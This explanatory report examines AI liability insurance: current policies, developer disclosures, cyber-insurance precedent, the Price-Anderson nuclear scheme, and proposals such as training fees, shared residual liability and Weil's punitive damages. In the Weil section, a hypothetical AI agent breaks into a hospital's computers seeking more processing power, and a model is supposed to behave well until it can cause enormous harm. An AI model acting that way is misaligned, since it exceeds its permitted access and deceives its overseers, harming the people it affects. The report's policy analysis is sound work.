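Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. It agrees on a level of accuracy with the customer, and pays if the system does worse. For example, a lender might insure a mortgage-screening tool against misjudging more than 2% of applications, and claim if it misjudges 5%. Munich Re has insured a tool of this kind after evaluating it itself. Underperformance is probably the easiest kind of AI risk to insure, because both sides can measure the error rate before they sign.

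Other specialists cover a wider range of failures, but with fairly low limits. In 2026 Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offered each customer up to $25 million for losses caused by failures such as false or inaccurate answers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in San Francisco offered up to $50 million. Neither limit would have covered the $129 million of harm that the Florida jury found in the Tesla case.

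Cover can also depend on who built the model. In October 2024 the insurer AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber policies, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. A firm that only uses ChatGPT cannot buy it. A company with its own model can tell the insurer what data it trained on and how it tested the result, which a firm using ChatGPT doesn't know.

Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, covers firms that use other companies' AI and includes cover for bodily injury. Testudo planned to turn away AI developers and firms that customise a model. Big I reports that Testudo's policy would not involve "invasive, time-consuming audits". Beazley, another insurer, asks applicants a fixed set of questions about how they manage AI. Insurers' checks range from testing the system to asking for very little. A policy without an audit is easier to sell, but it gives the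 insurer less basis for rewarding careful customers.

### What AI developers say about their own cover

In the documents for its planned share sale, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI incidents could cause (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have to tell investors what could go wrong, and their lawyers tend to include every risk, so these warnings don't mean that Anthropic expects a catastrophe.

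Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, also reports that the company's directors' insurance is getting more expensive and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

Anthropic can afford a very large claim from its own money. It had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But it has also promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). If a disaster drove its customers away, the computing suppliers would be claiming the same money as the victims.

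OpenAI's cover was reportedly small too. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that the company had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. If OpenAI's revenue is about $2 billion a month, as the Florida lawsuit alleges, that is less than five days' revenue and a small amount compared with what the company has to lose.

Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can set aside money for future claims, but the group bears all the risk unless the captive passes some to an outside reinsurer. It also gives outsiders no reason to inspect the parent, so it does little to change how carefully the developer works.

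Developers also pass risk to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. If the hardware shop pays OpenAI $6,000 a year for its chatbot and owes the injured man $2 million, it could recover at most $6,000 from OpenAI. If its insurer had added ISO's exclusion, the shop would have to pay the rest itself, and a small shop probably couldn't. The injured man never signed the contract, so he could still sue OpenAI, but he would face the same arguments about products and causation as the Florida families.

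### How an insurer could make a developer more careful

Insurers have sometimes improved safety across an industry. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write safety codes. State and local governments usually adopt such codes, partly because insurers set prices according to how strictly each community enforces them. Car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

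An AI insurer could similarly charge less to a developer that lets outsiders test its models, or refuse to cover one that does not keep records of what its agents do. Trout adds that insurers can coach policyholders, refuse to pay when a company has broken the policy's conditions, fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Insurers have a financial reason to do all this, since preventing accidents reduces the claims they have to pay.

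Insurers will find safety measures harder to judge for AI than for fire. An inspector can see whether a warehouse has sprinklers, and insurers know from many past fires that sprinklers work. An insurer could easily check that a developer ran a particular safety test before releasing a model, but it is much harder to tell whether a model that passed the test will behave well when millions of people use it for purposes that nobody tested.

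The size of the policy also limits how much an insurer will spend to prevent harm. Suppose a developer has a $50 million policy, and its model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. An inspection that cut the chance to 1% would prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year but save the insurer an average of only $500,000, so the insurer would not spend more than that on it. Like Shavell's company with few assets, the insurer would bear only a small part of the loss. Larger policies would give insurers more reason to inspect, but they also create more moral hazard.

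### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Institute for Law & AI) that cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and that it did poorly at making companies safer. They also argue that insurers will be unable to model many of the most significant AI risks or persuade policyholders to take useful precautions.

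Cyber insurers began with very little data. State laws made companies report breaches of personal data, but companies mostly kept quiet about other attacks to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The data insurers did collect soon went out of date because attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. AI could make this worse. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found in June 2026 that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours.

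Insurers also never found a good way to check how secure a company was. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount.

Competition helped to keep the questionnaires in place. If one insurer demands a month of testing by outside experts and another asks only for a completed form, most customers will choose the second, so the first may lose business even if it is right about the risk. The same pressure is visible in AI insurance, where Testudo promotes its lack of invasive audits as a selling point.

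Even a cyber insurer willing to lose customers would have struggled to know which protections to demand, because insurers' claims files often did not show which ones a company had in place when an attack succeeded. The lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes didn't want this written down, in case someone used it in court. Insurance helped companies limit their liability, but the industry learned little about how to prevent attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do the same for AI developers, for example by requiring symbolic safeguards that look good in a lawsuit.

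They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. This fits the evidence from Waymo. Their argument is strongest for harms like the Florida shooting or an attack with AI-designed malware, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

CSIS accepts most of this history but argues that cyber insurance failed because nobody built the tools it needed, such as shared incident data and auditable standards. It wants the federal government to collect reports of AI incidents and governments to license independent firms that verify safety claims. Both measures would help, but an incident database takes years to fill, and the models would keep changing in the meantime.

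Insurers know very little about how their customers use AI. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, most answers reflected opinion more than data, and the market association acknowledged that insurers collect little information on AI when they sell a policy. Developers also withhold some of their most capable models from the public for safety reasons. Gallagher Re concluded that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

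### One insurer for the largest developers

Trout, who works for AIUC, thinks insurance could still make frontier AI developers safer, but not as the market now works. Insurance can improve safety only where something is already making companies too careless. Trout finds several such problems among AI developers:

- They are racing for market share.
- Safety research costs money at the start, and much of the benefit goes to rivals.
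- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of the whole industry, but that company would bear only part of the damage.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.
- Some developers may not have enough money to pay for the worst accidents.

Insurance adds less when a product hurts the customer who bought it, because customers will avoid a product known to be dangerous. Trout thinks insurance could help most with rare disasters that injure people other than the customer. The newsletter Hyperdimensional observes that managers tend to set such extreme costs aside instead of preparing for them. An insurer covering these disasters can't ignore the costs, because it has to put a price on them.

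Trout therefore proposes a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes. The law would forbid them from relying on a captive alone, and ideally they would buy the cover from a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual could not lose a developer to a laxer rival. It could also afford experts and research, because no competitor would get the results for free. Its members would pay for each other's disasters, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected.

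This addresses the problem of competition better than the problem of knowledge. A monopoly insurer could insist on months of testing, but it would still have to decide which tests show that a model is safe. A mutual with five or six members would also have few companies to share a loss, so a large disaster could exhaust its funds and leave the rest to a government backstop or the victims. The members would control how strict their own inspectors were, and might prefer lenient inspections for everyone. Because they are rivals, they would also be reluctant to let a jointly owned company's inspectors examine their unreleased models.

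Despite their differences, neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff expect ordinary insurers to make AI developers much safer without government help. Trout wants the government to create a market in which insurers can be strict. Schwarcz and Wolff want it to collect the information directly, and they praise California's 2025 law requiring large developers to report risks and safeguards. That law caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, so it relies far more on disclosure than on the threat of penalties.

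### Paying twice for the same injury

Trout thinks insurance would work best under strict liability. Many legal scholars also favour strict liability for AI because victims will struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that it could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. His view may carry some weight with judges because he is working on the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

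Suppose a chatbot's advice puts a woman in hospital, and her health insurer pays the $100,000 bill. If the developer is also liable, its liability insurer pays for an injury that another policy already covers. The public pays for both policies, through health premiums and higher prices for AI. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication, because developers would have to pay for many more injuries. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability would leave people worse off if any extra safety is worth less to them than the extra cost of insurance.

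The argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to people with good health insurance. Health policies do not replace a dead parent's income, and some people have no health insurance. American health insurers can often recover what they paid from a victim's damages, which reduces the double payment but adds legal work. The possible safety benefit is also much larger for a catastrophe.

### What evidence could settle

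Much of this disagreement is about facts. Insurers could record inspection results and later compare them with each developer's incidents to see whether inspectors can tell careful developers from careless ones. If developers with good results had just as many incidents as those with poor results, Schwarcz and Wolff would look right. Researchers could also check whether premiums fall when a developer improves its safeguards, as they rarely did in cyber insurance.

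Showing that insurance itself makes companies safer would be harder. Companies that know they are taking risks may be keener to buy cover, so insured companies could look less safe than uninsured ones even if the insurance helped. A legislature that made AI insurance compulsory could reduce this problem by starting the requirement at different times for different companies, as Texas did with its oil producers. This would work for the thousands of businesses that use AI, but there are too few frontier developers for such a comparison.

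Researchers could also, in principle, answer Geistfeld's question by estimating how many injuries strict liability prevents and how much duplicate cover it pays for. The risk of catastrophe is harder to estimate, because a year without a disaster is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1% as if it is 0.5%. Rather than wait for enough disasters to distinguish the two, insurers would have to learn from near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in, and they may disagree with developers about what counts as a near miss.

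Better data would not settle whether private insurers should set safety rules for the public. CSIS, which wants them to do more of this, concedes that they are unelected and have no duty to consider anything beyond their own losses. An insurer's incentive to prevent harm comes from having to pay for it, so it has little reason to worry about harm for which no court would make its customer pay.

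## Liability for catastrophes: the nuclear insurance scheme and its proposed copies for AI

In the 1950s, Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but an accident could cause more harm than they could insure against. Electricity companies and their suppliers feared that a single accident could ruin them, and insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the nuclear industry's liability to the public and settled in advance where the money would come from. Several proposals for AI copy parts of the Act.

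### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Under the original Price-Anderson Act, insurers covered the first $60 million of harm, the federal government promised the next $500 million, and nobody owed anything beyond that. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with payments from the industry. By November 1982, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the 80th large reactor, these payments had replaced the government's share for large reactors, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021).

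The table shows the current arrangements for a large reactor, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
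| 5% surcharge, if needed | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm to the public. The insurers pay $500 million, and the reactor owners split the other $9.5 billion. They owe $100 million per reactor, regardless of which reactor failed or how well each one is run. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the money would take more than four years.

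If the harm exceeds $16.3 billion, victims cannot make the industry pay the rest. Congress has committed itself to reviewing such a disaster and taking whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate victims fully and promptly. But the Act does not say where the money would come from, so victims would depend on a vote in Congress after the accident.

Reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the shared payments and still come under the old $560 million limit. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors might need only one insurance policy of up to $74 million, with the government paying for further harm up to the limit.

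### One place to claim

A faulty valve, a design error and a contractor's mistake could all contribute to the same meltdown. Without a special rule, victims might have to sue several companies, each blaming the others. The operator's insurance therefore covers anyone legally liable for the accident, except the federal government. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, victims can claim from the operator without first finding out which supplier was at fault.

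Channelling also helps insurers. If every supplier bought its own nuclear policy, an insurer might have to pay out on several policies for one accident, so it would offer less cover on each. But channelling creates moral hazard among suppliers, since someone else's policy pays for their mistakes.

For the most serious accidents, companies also give up most of their legal defences. Victims then have to prove only that the radiation caused their injury or damage and how much they lost, not that the company was careless. They can sue up to three years after they learned, or should have learned, of the injury and its cause. Causation can still be difficult to prove, because a cancer that appears 20 years after an accident may look like any other cancer.

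### What Three Mile Island cost

The scheme's largest test so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours of the governor advising pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. They gave families money for food and lodging and asked them to return any left over. The families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

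The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Insurers had paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. This was well within the $140 million of insurance available, and no American nuclear accident has required the shared payments from other owners.

Channelling made it easier to claim but did not end expensive lawsuits. Between 1957 and 2018, nuclear insurers spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents. Roughly $371 million of that went on expenses, mostly for defending class actions. The insurers told Arceneaux and colleagues that most of those class actions had no legal basis. Even so, when a law removes the need to prove fault, the parties can still have much to dispute about whether the accident caused the harm.

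A worse accident could easily exceed the limit. Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors melted down, caused more than $200 billion of damage on a broad count that includes replacement electricity and harm to reputations. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of over $90 billion in damages to the public, and calculates that the American limit for a similar three-reactor accident would be $47.8 billion. The Fukushima plant's owner agreed not to limit its payments to victims, but needed support from a government-backed fund to make them. Unlimited liability therefore does not protect taxpayers when the company has too little money to pay.

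### How much is the limit worth?

A limit on liability is a subsidy even if no accident ever causes enough damage to reach it. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), compares it to the government paying for his car insurance, which would help him whether or not he crashed. The size of the subsidy is much harder to estimate.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated that the limit gave each reactor a subsidy of $60 million a year before 1982 and $22 million a year after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988. They extrapolated from the premiums that insurers charged for the insured part of the risk. Heyes and a colleague later corrected an error in the method, which cut the estimates by a factor of about ten.

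Heyes trusts neither set of estimates, because the method assumes that the insurer knows the true chance of a disaster and has priced it correctly. He thinks nobody knows that chance, and calls this "symmetric ignorance".

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, from 2008, used engineering estimates instead and put the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor. It reports that a $500 billion accident would happen on average three times every 100 million years. Multiplying those figures gives only $15,000 a year, so the published explanation does not account for the $600,000 estimate. But even a subsidy of $6 million would add only about 1% to the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant.

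The small estimates are hard to reconcile with the industry's view that nobody would build reactors without the limit. A company that could buy full cover for another $600,000 a year would be unlikely to abandon a power station over that expense. The likely explanation is that it could not buy such cover at any price, and that investors dislike a tiny chance of ruin much more than its average cost suggests. That makes the limit valuable to investors even if the expected cost to the public is small.

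### Did the scheme make reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells the compulsory cover, describes in *Engineering for Safety* how its engineers inspect plants and recommend ways to reduce losses. ANI also adjusts premiums for a reactor's operating record. But the reactor's size and location usually affect the premium more, and an owner can do little about either once the reactor is running. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. A 20% discount for excellent safety would save about $220,000 a year, which would not pay for much extra safety.

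Insurers also hold back about three-quarters of each premium for ten years and refund whatever the industry's claims have not used up. In 2018 they returned about 92% of the money they had held back from 2008 premiums. Because the refund depends on the whole industry's claims, an owner also benefits when other owners are careful.

The shared payments give owners a stronger reason to watch each other, since any of them could owe $166 million per reactor for another owner's accident. The industry runs an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites research that found it very effective. In one case, a utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

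The liability scheme's effect on safety is hard to isolate. Congress created the shared payments in 1975, but the industry founded the institute only after the Three Mile Island accident four years later, although each reactor owed at most $5 million when the scheme began. The accident also led to stricter regulation and showed owners what a meltdown would cost them. Trout attributes the institute's success partly to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the threat of government action. In 2002, Heyes found little or no hard evidence on whether limiting liability had made plants less safe.

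Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by power companies, may be the insurer with the strongest influence, even though it covers damage to its members' own plants and does not pay the public. It requires members to join the institute and employs its own nuclear engineers. It can also demand ten times a member's annual premium after a disaster, though it has never done so, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*.

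A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, so even a selfish owner has a financial reason to prevent one. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, more than 20 times what insurers paid to the public. An AI developer might not have the same incentive to be careful, because its computers would be undamaged if its model helped someone release a virus.

### Strict liability up to $200 billion

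In 2024, Trout proposed a version of the Price-Anderson Act for AI. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout later proposed a single mutual insurer for AI developers, an idea that also draws on nuclear insurance.

Trout argues against the objection that a liability limit subsidises danger, because every company's liability is already limited in practice by what it can pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster. Limiting its liability to $200 billion would not reduce the amount victims could collect from it, and compulsory insurance for the full $200 billion would give them four times as much.

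The reply works only if the limit is higher than the developer's assets. If Congress copied the nuclear scheme's limit of $16.3 billion, a developer with $130 billion in assets would owe much less than it could afford, and would have less reason to be careful than under ordinary liability.

Trout doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. But doing less may be right for a business whose expected harm exceeds its value. Trout answers that AI may also bring large benefits that developers cannot charge for, so premiums should stay affordable. Heyes rejected a similar argument for nuclear power. He thought a government wanting to help an industry should give it money instead, which would not weaken its reasons to be careful.

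Liability limits also tend to outlast the reasons for them. Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years while a new industry established itself. In 2024, Congress extended the NRC's authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065.

It is not clear who would sell $200 billion of insurance. If the chance of a disaster that would use up the full cover is one in 1,000 a year, a fair annual premium would be $200 million, which the largest developers could afford. But insurers would need access to the full $200 billion even if the disaster happened in the first year. Nuclear insurers, with almost 70 years of experience, offer only $500 million per site.

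Catastrophe bonds could raise some of the difference. Investors would put, say, $1 billion into a trust in return for high interest, and the trust would pay that money to victims if a specified AI disaster occurred. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, and the interest investors demanded would show how dangerous they thought the developer was. But the contract would have to define the disaster precisely, and investors know no better than insurers how likely such a disaster is.

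Another difficulty with making only the developer liable is that, while a nuclear operator controls its plant, a developer may have little control over a customer who removes a model's safeguards or connects it to a city's water supply. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that customers matter less as models become more autonomous. This is plausible for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but much less so for one that customers can download and alter. Relieving those customers of liability would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

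### A fee before each training run

Some disasters would cost more than private insurers could pay. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer and charge developers in advance. A developer would pay a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size. If the government expected a disaster to cost $1 trillion and put the chance that the new model would cause one at one in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. Safeguards that halved the chance would save the developer $50 million.

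The fee for the government's old promise to cover nuclear accidents did not reward owners for running their reactors safely. For most reactors, the government charged $30 a year for every 1,000 kilowatts of heat the reactor could produce, so the owner of a typical large reactor, which could produce 3 million kilowatts, would have paid $90,000 a year however well they ran it.

Trout would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In simplified form:

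score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

If experts typically predicted that 15% would choose "one in 10,000", those who chose it get a positive score if 30% do and a negative score if only 10% do. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others realise, so each expects to score best by answering honestly, provided most others are honest too.

A developer could still gain from understating its own risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and ensuring that most of the experts are independent. Developers would then have less reason to understate the danger, though they might exaggerate it to raise their rivals' fees.

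The fees would depend heavily on the survey questions. Trout gives the example of asking how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If that were the only question, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same fee for models of the same size, and the scheme would repeat the mistake of charging reactors by their output. The government would also have to ask about particular safeguards and check that developers used them.

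The method also cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. If 200 experts are guessing, their average is still a guess, even if they all answer honestly. Heyes's point about symmetric ignorance applies here as much as to nuclear insurance. But the government has to act on some estimate of the danger anyway, and a rough fee may be better than none. A tenfold error would still be expensive. If the real chance in the example were one in 1,000, the fee should have been $1 billion.

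Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, because one developer's discoveries can help all the others. The government would add money to projects that several developers supported. The total for a project would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and 4 squared is 16), of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. Developers could cheat by secretly paying each other to contribute, so the scheme would need penalties for collusion.

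### Making rivals pay what is left

Under a proposal called shared residual liability, the developer that caused a disaster would pay first. If it ran out of money and insurance, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. For example, if one of five frontier developers caused $300 billion of harm but could pay only $100 billion, each of the other four would owe $50 billion.

Under residual liability, a developer would lose everything before its rivals owed anything, so it would have at least as much reason to be careful as it has now. Under the nuclear scheme, by contrast, a reactor owner whose plant fails pays no more of the shared bill than any other owner.

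A developer's rivals would also have a reason to monitor it. If a careful developer has four rivals, each with a 0.5% chance a year of causing such a disaster, and must pay $50 billion each time one does, it would pay an average of $1 billion a year (4 × 0.5% × $50 billion). Persuading one rival to halve its risk would save it an average of $125 million a year. Developers' staff understand each other's technology better than most insurers or officials do, so they could make good inspectors.

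Competition law might restrict how much AI developers could tell each other about unreleased models. A developer might do everything right and still go bankrupt paying for a catastrophe caused by a rival it had no power to stop. The nuclear scheme avoids this by limiting each owner's payments and spreading them over several years. A similar limit for AI developers would make the payments affordable but leave less money for victims.

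It can also be hard to collect money that companies have only promised to pay. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* examined the insurance requirements for reactors owned by limited liability companies. If owners fail to pay after an accident, the nuclear insurers' pool will advance up to $30 million per accident, which is less than one-fifth of what the owner of a single reactor could owe.

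Joint liability may also favour established companies. A new developer with $1 billion cannot credibly promise $50 billion. If the law bars that developer from the market, the existing five face less competition, but if the law exempts it from joint liability, the most dangerous work could move to companies with little to lose. Setting each company's share by its revenue or computing power would help small companies, though they still could not pay for the disasters they caused.

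### Extra damages for a warning

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for the risk of disasters that have not happened. When a developer had to pay for a smaller accident that revealed a risk of something far worse, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while looking for more processing power, and causes $10 million in damage. Experts persuade the jury that one in every 10,000 accidents like this would grow into a $10 trillion disaster, which nobody could pay for. That is an average of $1 billion per accident, so the jury awards $1 billion in punitive damages on top of the $10 million.

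Before the accident, the developer had a 10% chance each year of causing one, and could have cut this to 5% by spending $20 million a year on precautions. With compensatory damages alone, the precautions would have saved it an average of only $500,000 a year in damages. Punitive damages would have raised that saving to about $50 million a year, giving the developer good reason to pay for the precautions.

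Trout doubts that courts could do this well. Juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities from very little evidence. If one side's experts in the hospital case put the probability at one in 1,000 and the other side's put it at one in a million, the right award could be anything from $10 million to $10 billion. A developer facing that much uncertainty might spend its money on better lawyers instead of improving its safeguards.

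An award of 100 times the compensatory damages might also be unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. Weil's supporters could answer that the extra money pays for a real risk that the company created, and ask legislators to enact the rule. That would deal with some of Trout's objections, but the risk would still be difficult to estimate.

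Weil's rule would also make a developer careful only if it expected its dangerous models to cause small accidents before large ones. But a model might behave well until it had the chance to do enormous harm, or a terrorist might succeed with its help on the first attempt. A developer could also try to hide the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, or learn to prevent them without reducing the larger danger. The rule would work best for failures that happen often on a small scale, such as agents breaking into computers.

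### When nobody is left to pay

If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no one left to compensate and no court to order payment. Strict liability, insurance and residual liability all rely on developers fearing that they will have to pay, and in this case they never would. Even in a smaller catastrophe, a developer can lose no more than its assets. Residual liability raises the amount at stake, but only to what all the developers together can pay.

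Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay after extinction either. But the training fee works like a tax on dangerous activity, which the developer pays before any disaster, so it does not depend on anyone paying later. Developers would also pay Weil's punitive damages before a disaster, but only if a smaller accident happened first.

Charging a fee for the risk of extinction would require somebody to put a price on extinction. At $10 million per life, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean a fee of $80 billion for a single training run, more than most companies could raise. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the fee amounts to a ban, and a regulator could more simply forbid the training until the developer showed that the risk was much lower. Trout presents both schemes as additions to regulation, partly because the research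 they fund should help regulators write better rules.

### Two bills in Illinois

OpenAI backed a bill that would limit liability in a much simpler way, as Wired reported and Tolomia (2026) summarised in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), in February 2026. It would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

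Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

The Illinois bill would limit developers' liability without giving the public most of what it received in return under the Price-Anderson Act. That Act limits the damages nuclear victims can recover, but it also requires insurance and shared payments from the industry, and victims of the worst accidents do not have to prove fault. Under the Illinois bill, a developer whose ordinary carelessness injured enough people would owe them nothing.

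That means a careless developer whose model did $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, but could owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. The published safety protocol might help a little, because a developer that ignored its own promises would find it harder to deny being reckless. A developer that was merely careless could still escape liability for the largest accidents.

Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026). It would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan, and would set up a system for reporting risks of incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. As Fortune describes it, the bill extends liability for harm to children but addresses mass harm mainly by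 requiring disclosure.

Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. On 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly, the state senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides whether and where a bill goes next. The bill does not appear to have moved since.
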